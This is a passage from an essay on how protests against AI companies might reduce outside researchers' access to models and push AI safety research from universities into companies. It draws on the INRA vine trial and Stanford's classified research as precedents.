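Third, companies may give outside researchers less access to their models. Bad publicity drove away INRA's partners in its first GM vine trial. An AI company might likewise stop working with a university if protesters kept using the results against the company, or if it feared that an activist would join the project to collect secrets. Researchers could still study models that anyone can download, but they might miss problems that appear only in the most capable ones. Companies also restrict access to prevent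 theft and misuse, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether protest was the reason for a restriction.

Finally, safety research could move from universities into companies, much as some of Stanford's classified research moved to the Stanford Research Institute. AI safety researchers were already joining companies before the protests began, and better pay and more computing power are enough to explain why. Protest could speed this up by making campus work difficult, or slow it down by making company jobs less respectable. If more of the research moves, companies will have more control over which safety problems their researchers study and what they publish.
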